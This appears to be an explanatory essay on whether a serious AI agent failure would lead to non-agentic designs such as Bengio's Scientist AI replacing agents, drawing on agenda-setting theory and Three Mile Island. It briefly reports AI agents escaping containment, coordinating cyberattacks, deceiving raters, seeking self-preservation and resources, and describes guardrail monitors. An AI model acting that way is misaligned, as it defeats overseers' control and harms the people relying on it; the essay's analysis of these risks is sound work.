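# Whether a major AI agent failure would lead to safer designs replacing agents

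## AI agents, non-agentic alternatives and the ways a failure can end

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions, often over many steps and with little supervision. Some researchers think this way of building AI is inherently dangerous and prefer non-agentic AI, which answers, explains or predicts without pursuing goals of its own. One detailed proposal is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he launched to develop it. However, agents are already widely used, and a design that is better in theory seldom displaces a product people rely on. A serious failure might lead companies and governments to adopt a different design, or they might repair the agents they have and keep using them.

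### What makes a system an agent

The term "AI agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and compare two current company definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires a language model (a program that learns from text and produces text) to direct its own process and use of tools. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) offers a test that is easier to apply. Under this test, an agent receives a task in ordinary language, and while the system is running, a language model decides which actions to take, how many, and in what order.

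An engineer whose online shop is charging some customers twice might give the problem to a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that blend into one another: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. Here, the agent would search for the payment code without being told which files to open, read the error logs, change a few lines and run the tests. If a test fails, the failure message goes back into the model, which produces another edit. The loop ends only when the model replies without calling another tool, and Anthropic notes that a complex task can chain dozens of tool calls before that happens. In an unattended run, the engineer only writes a one-sentence request and reads the final report.

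*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy, which this example combines. It defines agency as the capacity to act intentionally, which is limited by the tools a system can use, and autonomy as the extent to which the system operates without a user's involvement. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unwatched all day. A coding agent that can change the live payment system but stops for approval before each change has more agency and less autonomy. After a failure, a developer can reduce agency by removing tools, or autonomy by adding approvals, and the system will still be an agent.

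### The same fault without an agent

Suppose the engineer has a non-agentic system instead. She gives it the code and the logs and asks what is causing the double charges. It returns three explanations with probabilities: the payment program resends a request after a timeout (60%), two servers process the same order (30%), and customers click the button twice (10%). It also identifies the check that would best distinguish them, which is whether the duplicate charges follow timeouts.

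The engineer checks and finds that they do. Suppose this pattern would appear 90% of the time if the first explanation were true and 20% of the time under either of the others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then raises the probability of the first explanation from 60% to 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 87%. The numbers are invented, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same procedure for laboratory science. The AI generates competing theories and suggests informative experiments, then humans run the experiments and give it the results as new data. In the shop, the engineer writes the fix, asks the AI how likely it is to break refunds, and installs it herself.

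Every step that touches the world therefore passes through a person. That is the safety feature, and it is also the cost.

### Scientist AI and its two uses

Scientist AI, as proposed in the 2025 paper, has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes the observed data, giving more weight to theories that fit the data and are simple to state. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. The averaging is meant to improve safety. If two theories explain the evidence equally well and only one of them predicts harm, the answer should reflect some of that risk instead of assuming that the harmless theory is correct.

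*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which centers on a Predictor that estimates how probable a statement is. An Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much as a proof sketch supports a theorem, and the Predictor evaluates them. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

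Two features of the training are meant to keep goals out of the Predictor. First, most text enters the training set as a record that a particular source made a claim, and the Predictor estimates separately whether the claim is true. A thousand web pages asserting that the Earth is flat would then be evidence about the people who wrote them. Second, nothing in the training favors a prediction because of the effects it has once someone receives it. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio compared current models to actors, who learn to imitate and to please, and his own proposal to a psychologist, who tries to understand people without copying them. The system is not yet fully built. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

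One proposed use is as a guardrail, a system that checks an agent's proposed actions and can block them. Suppose the shop's coding agent proposes a command that deletes every order it has identified as a duplicate. The guardrail first considers the plausible readings of the safety rules, since "do not destroy customer records" may or may not cover duplicates. It then estimates how likely the command is to cause harm. In the 2026 design, it compares that estimate with the risk of doing nothing. If the chance of harm is 4% with the command and 0.1% without it, running the command multiplies the odds of harm by about 42. The guardrail blocks the command if that multiple exceeds a preset limit. Bengio thinks a system without goals can supervise one that has them because predicting harm well requires a good model of the world but not an agent.

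The other use is as a substitute for agents, where people act on the probabilities and explanations themselves, as the engineer did. The 2025 paper argues that this can provide much of what society wants from advanced AI, above all scientific discovery.

After a failure, only the second use would replace the incumbent design, meaning the one already in wide use. A guardrail needs an agent to guard, so a company that adopted Scientist AI as a guardrail would be keeping that design.

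The distinction between agents and non-agentic systems is disputed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* pointed out that a program that only classifies chess moves by quality becomes a player, with no change to the model, once somebody treats its outputs as moves. This is correct for deployed systems, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and having other software execute the answers. The objection is weaker against the claim about hidden goals, because training on a fixed set of games does not reward a classifier for misjudging a move. But predictions about what people will adopt after an accident have to consider the whole deployed system, which is an agent if software carries out any model's outputs in a loop without a person choosing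 the steps.

### Why some researchers blame agency, and why agents sell

The 2025 paper breaks agency into three "pillars": intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). The paper claims that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways its authors fear, and that removing any one would therefore eliminate most of the danger. Scientist AI is supposed to keep intelligence, the pillar people most want, while having no goals and taking no action except reporting probabilities.

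Bengio and his co-authors doubt that current training can give AI agents good goals, which would be the obvious alternative to removing the goals. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and people write in pursuit of goals, including their own survival. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that rewarded behavior becomes more frequent, but flattering or deceiving the people who give the ratings can earn reward just as honest work can. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and his co-authors use the term "implicit agency" for the goal-directed behavior that may result, which no designer specified and which the system's answers may not reveal. An older argument also supports this doubt. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may come to pursue them whatever its official task.

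If this is right, fixing one kind of misbehavior at a time leaves the cause in place, and the danger grows as agents become more capable. In September 2026, Bengio applied the same account to that year's agent incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, though he presented it as a set of hypotheses. The weak point is the inference that developers should stop building general agents because they do not yet know how to set an agent's goals reliably. The 2025 paper defends this inference on grounds of precaution, because the worst outcome is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. It does not claim to have proved the problem insoluble. Someone who expects training and monitoring to improve quickly enough could accept all the evidence of deception and still prefer to repair agents.

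Bengio acknowledged the attraction of agents in the 2025 talk, saying that replacing some of the jobs people do requires long-term planning and agency, which gives companies a huge commercial incentive to supply both. The 2025 paper cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would have a present value on the order of 10 quadrillion dollars, and it lists military competition between states as a further pressure. For customers, the appeal is that agents need less of a person's time. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* observes that when agents write the code and a person has to check all of it, that person becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic, which sells agents, recommends having them check their own work first. The bottleneck would be worse with a non-agentic substitute, which needs the engineer at every step and not just at the end, whereas an agent could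 repair the shop's payment code overnight while she slept.

### Four ways a failure can end

Suppose a child falls from a wooden climbing frame in a public playground and is hurt. The town council can respond in several ways, and each has a counterpart among the possible responses to an AI agent failure.

| Outcome | Definition | In the playground | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | People change parts, procedures or oversight and keep the incumbent design in use | The council replaces the rotten bolts and inspects the frame every month | Developers add monitoring, approvals or a guardrail |
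| Supplier exit | The firm at fault leaves the market and rivals carry on with the same kind of design | The maker closes, and the council buys a similar frame from a competitor | The developer withdraws, and its customers move to another company's agent |
| Design replacement | A different design takes over the incumbent's function | The council puts up a low rope net for children to climb | Customers give the same work to people using a non-agentic system |
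| Retreat | People use or build less of the technology, and no rival design takes its place | The council removes the frame and sows grass | Customers go back to doing the work without AI |

The categories can overlap. One supplier may leave while the others patch, and one country may retreat while another patches. The category depends on what performs the old function once the response has settled, not on the size of the response, since a patch can cost billions and a replacement can be cheap. LawZero's plans include a borderline case. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says he eventually wants to explore using Scientist AI as a foundation for safe agents. Such a product would have a new core, but it would still be an agent by the definitions above because it would choose and take actions.

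A grounding or a pause doesn't belong in any of the four rows. When a regulator grounds an aircraft or a company suspends an AI system, nobody can yet tell whether the design will be repaired or removed. A pause shows that people took the failure seriously and may give supporters of a rival design time to argue for it, but it can lead to any of the four outcomes, including the return of the old design with modest changes.

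### The question

If people attribute a serious failure to an AI agent, which of these outcomes is likely, and does that depend on what was ready beforehand?

How governments and customers respond to a failure depends on what they believe caused it. New permissions will look like a sufficient remedy if they believe an engineer set the old ones wrongly, but not if they believe the failure is typical of goal-seeking systems. A "ready" substitute could be a theory, a working prototype, or a product that does the same job at a price customers will pay, and a regulator can require such a product far more easily than a theory. Readiness might also matter less than advocates of a substitute hope. If agents are valuable enough and a tolerable repair is available, even a finished Scientist AI could end up as a guardrail on the agents it was supposed to replace. A patch is the right response to some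 failures, so replacement would not always be the best outcome.

Reactor builders, aircraft makers, tanker owners, chemical companies and a robotaxi operator have all faced a version of this choice, and until recently their experience was the main evidence available. In 2026, AI agents escaped their containment and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had specified as a goal. Developers, customers and governments had to respond to these failures, and their responses provide some evidence from AI itself to compare with the four outcomes.

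## How disasters open and close chances for policy change

One disaster can lead to a new law within weeks, while another of similar size gets only a few days of news coverage. Political scientists have been trying to explain this difference since the 1980s, and many start from the multiple streams framework, which John Kingdon introduced in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*.

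### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon wanted to know why officials take up some subjects and neglect others. According to SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979 with people who worked on health and transportation policy in the United States. He concluded that policymaking consists of three processes, which he called streams, that run largely independently of one another.

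The problem stream contains the conditions competing for officials' attention. Officials learn about them from indicators such as accident rates, from feedback on existing programs, and from disasters. Kingdon thought statistics alone often fail to move anyone, and that a problem needs "a little push". The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have developed. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the politics stream as covering which party holds power, what interest groups want, and what elected officials think the public mood is.

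In the playground example from the previous section, falls from the climbing frame have appeared in the town's accident figures for years. A landscape architect has been urging councils to build low rope nets instead, and she has drawings and a price. An election then brings in councilors who campaigned on child safety, but none of this gets a net built. When a child falls and breaks an arm, parents, reporters and councilors all think about the playground for a few weeks, and the architect can offer her net as the answer. Kingdon calls such a period a policy window. The architect is a policy entrepreneur, someone who promotes a prepared solution and tries to attach it to a problem while the window is open.

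### Why the solution usually comes first

Kingdon found that governments often have a solution before they identify a problem for it to solve. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* reproduces the passages in which he explains why. He drew on an earlier theory by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who described organizations in which people already have solutions and look for problems to apply them to. People may promote a proposal because it could save their jobs or expand their departments, even when they have no particular problem in mind.

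Kingdon compared the mix of policy ideas circulating among specialists to the "primeval soup" in which molecules collided before life began. Specialists share papers, testify at hearings and draft bills, then revise their proposals when others object. Getting people used to an idea, which Kingdon called "softening up", can take years. The proposals that last are mostly those that specialists consider workable, consistent with their values, affordable and acceptable to the public.

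Kingdon wrote that successful policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at ..." (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). They need solutions ready because there is no time to start from scratch when a window opens. Attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can consider the options (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), so most windows close unused.

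The USA Patriot Act is an example of a solution that was ready. Congress passed it about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) points out that many, if not most, of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year after them, so the law could not have rested on its findings.

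Kingdon gives several reasons why policy windows close. Officials may fail to reach a decision and stop trying. The event may drop out of the news, or the people who cared about it may leave office. Nobody may have a workable proposal. Or officials may believe they have already dealt with the problem. This last reason matters most for anyone hoping to replace a design. After a playground accident, for example, a council that fits new bolts may stop listening to the architect who wants to replace the frame, even if the frame is still too high. A quick patch can therefore prevent a replacement that nobody has argued against.

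Birkland describes how groups that like things as they are can also slow the process until the alarm fades and people start to notice what the proposed changes would cost. These groups can win by waiting, because their opponents have to secure changes before the opportunity passes.

### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. It covered disasters and crises, but also a policymaker's personal experience and the sudden popularity of a symbol. One of his examples was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Birkland's definition is narrower and easier to test. As DeLeo and colleagues quote it, it has five parts:

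- The event is sudden, so the people it affects politically have no time to prepare their positions.
- It is relatively rare. A flood that arrives every spring has an established response.
- It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, which means a near miss can qualify.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or "community of interest". Airline passengers are such a community, and so are the customers of one AI product.
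- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, which makes it hard for an agency or an industry to settle the matter privately first.

Birkland calls an event that meets these criteria a *potential* focusing event because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will attract. He judges that by its effects, usually over the following two years. Even an enormous crisis may not meet the criteria. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, conclude that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in this sense, because experts had expected a pandemic and because the harms spread across the world over a long period.

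An AI agent failure could easily fall short of the last criterion. The developer usually has the logs, so it may know what happened weeks before the public does and have an explanation and a fix ready when the news breaks.

### Four kinds of disaster in Congress

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. His main evidence came from Congress. He measured how much the agenda grew after each event and related that growth to the event's size, such as deaths or the value of damaged property, and its scope, or how many people it might reasonably affect. He also looked at who testified at hearings and what they discussed.

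The clearest contrast is between oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified in Congress more often than before and were more likely to mention specific spills by name. Oil companies testified less often, and they discussed spills in general but avoided that one. Television was showing oiled birds, so the companies had little to gain from mentioning it. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, nuclear industry representatives were much more willing to come to Congress and discuss the accident, which had done no visible damage. They presented it as proof that backup safety systems worked.

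Birkland's explanation is partly about images and partly about which groups were already organized. The oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over legislation, and groups were ready to push a bill through. Groups were also organized around nuclear power, but they had been fighting each other for years, so each side used the accident to support the case it was already making. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for research and safer buildings, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes, and the discussion after them was mostly about relief for the places they had hit.

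An organized policy community matters because someone has to bring a proposal to hearings and keep pressing for it after public attention fades. That community may not be the one that wants change. If an AI agent caused a disaster tomorrow, the companies that sell agents could send many expert witnesses. Supporters of non-agentic AI could send some well-known scientists, but they have no industry backing.

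Birkland later acknowledged that his original models measured how much people discussed an event but not what they said about it. He also notes that researchers tend to study fields prone to disaster, which may make disasters look more influential than they are.

### Attention, policy change and learning

Attention after a disaster does not guarantee a new policy, and governments can adopt one without having learned the right lesson. School shootings in the United States regularly dominate the news and Congress's agenda, but they seldom lead to major policy changes. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that in such bitter disputes each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to crowd out the others.

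COVID-19 also drew enormous attention. The same researchers counted references to it and to earlier outbreaks, including SARS and Ebola, in the *New York Times* and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020, and found that the pandemic had a profound effect on both. But writing in the pandemic's second year, they found no sign yet of robust lessons that would help with similar diseases.

Policy can also change a great deal without much learning. In 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into it. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the September 11 attacks gave little reason for this reorganization. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well, and the more obvious failures were in areas such as intelligence.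 The reorganization then drew attention and expertise away from natural disasters, continuing a decline that began before the attacks. When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, the federal response was widely seen as a failure, although Birkland allows that a storm of that size might have overwhelmed any agency.

Researchers also distinguish instrumental learning, which is about whether existing rules and tools work, from social learning, which is about how people define a problem and its underlying causes. Social learning can lead people to ask whether they should continue an activity at all. After an oil spill, instrumental learning might produce better tanker inspections, while social learning might lead people to reconsider shipping oil from Alaska. With AI agents, instrumental learning would normally lead to a patch, such as better monitoring. Switching to non-agentic systems would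 require social learning, because people would have to conclude that the goal-seeking design was itself the problem.

Developers may also be unable to explain why an AI system failed. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt frontier AI development. It contrasts AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft and could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. When an AI system misbehaves, the page argues, its developer retrains it until the bad behavior becomes rare, and nobody finds out exactly what went wrong. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since logs can often show which permission or instruction let an agent do damage. But they may not show why the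 agent chose to do it, and the case against agents depends on that explanation.

### Causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that people see a hardship as bad luck, rather than a political problem, until they believe human action caused it and could prevent it. A causal story is a public account of what caused a harm. It implies who or what must change, so groups compete to have theirs accepted. Those who might be blamed have a reason to describe the harm as an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

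Suppose the online shop's coding agent deletes a month of customer records while it is removing duplicate charges. Several stories would fit.

| Causal story | What people think went wrong | Obvious remedy | Outcome it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator error | The engineer gave a careless instruction | Train or discipline engineers | Patch |
| Bad management | The shop let an agent change live records without backups or approvals | Require supervision and fine shops that skip it | Patch |
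| Negligent supplier | The developer ignored earlier reports of deletions | Ban or sue that developer | Supplier exit |
| Faulty component | The agent's method for spotting duplicates was wrong | Fix the software or add a guardrail | Patch |
| Bad design | Systems that pursue goals will sometimes do harm to reach them | Stop giving this work to agents | Design replacement or retreat |

All the rows could be true at once. The engineer may have been careless, the shop may have been badly run, and the agent may have put too much weight on finishing its task. But only the last explanation is a reason to replace agents, and it is the hardest to establish from one accident. Someone who blames the engineer can point to the message she typed, while someone who blames the design has to show that other agents, given sensible instructions by other people, would do similar things.

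In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland says he thinks a disaster first multiplies the explanations and solutions under discussion, and that the range shrinks as time passes and people discard ideas that are illegal, impractical or politically hopeless. He once expected disasters to narrow debate by bringing the real cause into focus, but now calls that view incomplete at best. People blamed the Exxon Valdez spill on an inattentive crew, lax regulation of tankers and the country's appetite for oil. The September 11 hijackers got weapons through airport security and then into unlocked cockpits. Congress addressed both of these seemingly specific problems, but the attacks also revived a wide range of older proposals, from better bomb detectors to tighter controls on airport workers.

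Which explanations of a disaster lead to policy depends heavily on what the institution in charge can do. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, careless parents and poor funding, among other things. Congress could not easily censor entertainment, it does not run schools, and the gun lobby was strong enough to block gun control, so Congress concentrated on harsher penalties and money for school security and violence prevention. The same could happen with AI. A regulator that can fine companies but cannot approve or reject designs is likely to treat an agent failure as bad management, because it can act on that explanation.

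### What the theory leaves out

Kingdon's framework explains how issues reach the government agenda and when officials can adopt a proposal. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) similarly measures success by whether a government selects an idea and formally adopts it. Birkland measured hearings and testimony. None of this work covers what engineers build afterward.

Studies that count new laws are a poor guide to whether one design will replace another. After a bad agent failure, a legislature might require companies to report incidents, raise the fines for negligence and pay for more inspectors. Political scientists would rightly call this a major policy change, but every company could still be using the same kind of agent a year later. A design can also disappear without any new law if insurers refuse to cover it or customers stop buying it, and a study that counts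 laws would miss that.

The theory can help predict whether a policy window will open and who is placed to use it, but it treats a patch and a design replacement as the same kind of success. The law that followed the Exxon Valdez spill is a useful test because it went further than most by prescribing how ships must be built.

### The debate over AI warning shots

Writers on AI risk also debate this, mostly by asking whether a "warning shot" would lead governments to act. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger believable. Losing control of an AI system sounds like science fiction to many officials, so a real accident might persuade them more than arguments would. Some people who favor strict regulation openly say they hope for such an accident.

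Some people hope that a disaster would lead to safer AI designs. Critics find this hope callous and think it misunderstands how people react to disasters. They argue that an event persuades only those who are already prepared to interpret it. If an AI system running intensive-care equipment caused several thousand deaths, the news would probably come from one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power failure and another a faulty update, and their lawyers would have reasons to prefer different explanations. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have made up their minds or stopped following the story.

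Climate disasters provide some evidence for the critics. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the southeastern United States in 2024. The University of Gothenburg's *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (2026) reports that the storm changed neither people's views on climate change nor their intention to vote for politicians who favor stricter climate policies. The parallel is imperfect, because most Americans already had an opinion about climate change and far fewer have a settled one about AI agents. People without a settled opinion could be easier to persuade, or they could have no idea what to conclude from an AI agent failure.

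According to If Anyone Builds It, people around 2010 sometimes argued that the world would take notice if an AI were ever caught lying to its creators or trying to escape. Both had happened in tests by 2025, and the page describes the general reaction as "a collective shrug". The incidents were easy to dismiss because they happened in contrived laboratory settings and only some of the time.

Several writers have published lists of the conditions an effective warning shot would have to meet. On one list, the event has to be likely to happen and to come early enough for a response to help. It should also be visceral, sudden and unexpected, and people must attribute it to AI. It has to produce a backlash against AI development, and a workable response must already exist. Another list, on international agreements, adds harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and an institution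 able to organize a response. Its best example is the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986, after which countries agreed on two treaties, on early notification and on assistance, within about five months. They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, employed the necessary experts and had the Soviet Union as a member.

Much of this overlaps with the work of Kingdon, Birkland and Stone. An available response corresponds to Kingdon's policy stream, and attribution corresponds to what Stone calls a causal story, once that story has won acceptance. But two of the conditions conflict. An event has to be unexpected to change anyone's mind, yet people need some prior understanding of the danger to see what the event means. Surprise also helps developers defend themselves, because, as DeLeo and colleagues observe, people who accept an event as unforeseeable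 blame it less on human failings and more on chance. The most useful event for a critic of agents would therefore be one that shocks the public but that experts had publicly predicted in enough detail that developers could not call it a freak accident.

Backlash is the condition that political scientists discuss least, and it may be the hardest to satisfy. A failure could strengthen the case for more capable AI. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a terrorist who uses an AI to create a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the world now urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, they might say that a smarter system would have recognized the trick. Anthropic made a similar argument in November 2025, after it disrupted a hacking campaign that used its own coding agent. It said that the abilities that made the agent useful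 to attackers also made it crucial for defense.

This argument is self-serving, but it can still be right. If attackers have capable agents, defenders who give theirs up may well be worse off. The argument is much weaker when the agent caused the harm while doing its assigned job. The shop owner whose records vanished could stop using an agent without becoming more vulnerable to other people's agents. Even then, a developer could say that a more intelligent model would have understood which records mattered, and sometimes that would be true.

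A larger disaster would not necessarily make policy change more likely. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a model of climate policy in which a disaster has two opposing effects. It makes the danger more vivid, which raises support for prevention, but it also destroys output and forces governments to spend money on rebuilding. Under some conditions the second effect is stronger, and more extreme disasters are less likely to lead to policies that cut emissions. This is a theoretical result about climate, but something similar could follow a severe AI failure, because the engineers and officials best able to evaluate a new design would be busy restoring the systems that had failed.

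Some advocates of regulation don't think a disaster is necessary. They point out that governments understood the destructive power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and they expect politicians to take AI seriously once they realize that it threatens them personally. *If Anyone Builds It* also advises against waiting for a disaster, but it allows that a shock could be politically useful. Its example is the American invasion of Iraq after September 11. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some people in the government already wanted to topple its leaders, and the attacks gave them an excuse. On this account, a minor AI accident could lead to a sweeping ban if enough officials already wanted one. This is consistent with Kingdon's account of policy change, but the Iraq example also shows that the response to a disaster may not address its cause.

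### When failures become familiar

Most of this discussion is about one dramatic event, but AI failures may arrive as a long series of smaller ones. The evidence is mixed on whether such a series helps or hurts the case for change.

Kingdon thought that events close together could reinforce one another. When he interviewed transportation specialists, every mention of aviation accidents came in 1979, soon after a midair collision over San Diego and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago. A second accident soon after the first can make both look like part of a trend. DeLeo and colleagues cite later research suggesting that policy windows tend to open because of accumulated experience with a problem rather than single events. Recent news of similar events can also help a story spread. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes research that matched pairs of similar events, only one of which had set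 off a surge of coverage lasting at least a week. The political and cultural background mattered, including whether similar items had been in the news lately, as did the amount of competing news.

Birkland warned in 2019 that events may stop focusing attention if they become frequent. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) reports a similar decline in attention, using Google searches to track public interest in 18 hurricanes over a year. Six of the storms came before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. The researchers blame political polarization and the flood of information and misinformation in those years, which they think also weakened the stories advocates tell about disasters. But six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes vary greatly in strength and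 in where they land. People may also have been getting their information from sources other than Google.

The two findings are compatible if what matters is whether people learn something new from each event. A second crash of the same aircraft model suggests a defect, but people learn little from a fortieth hurricane. If agents deleted somebody's records every week, the hundredth deletion might get less attention than the first even if it did far more damage. An advocate of a different design would then do better to show that the deletions had a common cause than to wait for a more damaging one.

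## Three Mile Island and the light-water reactor

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its nuclear fuel. The water also slows down neutrons, the particles that split atoms in the fuel, which keeps the chain reaction going. Nearly all American power reactors were of this type in March 1979, when one of them partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Engineers in several countries were already working on reactors that they expected to withstand the mistakes that led to the accident without damage. None of these designs replaced the light-water reactor, even though American utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors of any kind.

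### The accident, step by step

The reactor had two separate loops of water. In the primary loop, high-pressure water carried heat from the core, which held the fuel, to steam generators, where the heat boiled water in the secondary loop. The steam drove a turbine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes what went wrong in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, and then the reactor did. A shutdown ends the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, so the core still needs cooling.

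Pressure rose in the primary loop, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam for more than two hours. Nobody in the control room knew, because the valve's indicator light had gone out and the operators took that to mean the valve was closed. The light tracked only the electrical signal to the valve, not the valve's position.

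The operators also had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. The vessel is always full in normal operation, so the designers had seen no need for one. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the primary loop, which read high. Emergency pumps had started automatically and risked filling the pressurizer completely. The operators had learned to avoid this, so they cut back the emergency flow. By then, pressure in the loop had dropped so far that the main coolant pumps began to shake, and the operators turned them off. The water level fell below the top of the core, and about half of the core melted.

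The effects outside the plant were mild. According to the NRC, the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem above background. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural radiation in the area gives 100 to 125 millirem a year. The maximum dose from the accident at the edge of the site was less than 100 millirem. Studies by Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh, among others, found that the effects on health were negligible. The financial damage was much larger, since the owner lost a new reactor and the cleanup, which lasted until 1993, cost about $1 billion.

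### How investigators divided the blame

President Jimmy Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission attributed the accident to "a series of human, institutional, and mechanical failures". Equipment failures started it and made the state of the plant hard to recognize. The operators then made decisions that turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious one. But the commission found that deficient training had left them unprepared, so part of the blame fell on the people who trained and supervised them.

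The commission also criticized the NRC for paying too much attention to equipment and too little to the people running it. The agency collected a great deal of data on operating experience but had no systematic way to look for patterns. In September 1977, the same type of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators discovered the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover the core at a plant running at higher power. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

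In *Three Mile Island* (1980), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed eight investigative reports on the accident. Most investigators blamed some combination of faulty equipment, inadequate training, poor design and bad procedures. The NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

Kemeny's commission concluded that the fundamental problems lay with people more than with equipment. This explanation favored fixes such as better training and a more alert regulator, which would leave the light-water reactor in place. Critics of the industry replied that human and equipment failures could not be separated so neatly, since some machines put an unrealistic burden on the people who run them. In *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research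 agency serving Congress, noted that most studies had faulted the operators more than the hardware, and took this as a sign that light-water reactors were less forgiving of human error than they might be.

The same mistakes could therefore justify retraining the operators or replacing the reactor. But retraining could start immediately, and people could support it without agreeing on whether the design was at fault.

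### What the regulator and the industry changed

The NRC's action plan contained about 180 requirements for operating plants. Utilities had to improve relief valves, automatic shutdown systems and the backup pumps that feed the steam generators. They also had to install better instruments and controls so operators could tell what was happening inside the reactor. Operators received more training, and plants had to meet stricter staffing rules.

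Emergency planning changed too. Plants must now notify the NRC immediately of significant events, and they rehearse their response several times a year. State and local agencies join FEMA and the NRC in drills. At least two NRC inspectors work full-time at each plant and check daily whether it is following the rules.

The industry also founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Utilities had good reason to police one another because, as the Office of Technology Assessment observed, another accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. In 1985 INPO set up an academy that reviews and accredits each plant's training programs. In *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, credits INPO with a steady improvement in performance. The association has an obvious interest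 in that conclusion, but the output figures are consistent with it. Matthew Wald reports in the *Breakthrough Journal* that early pressurized-water reactors commonly had capacity factors of around 60%, meaning that they produced about 60% of what they would have at full power all year. The average is now above 90%.

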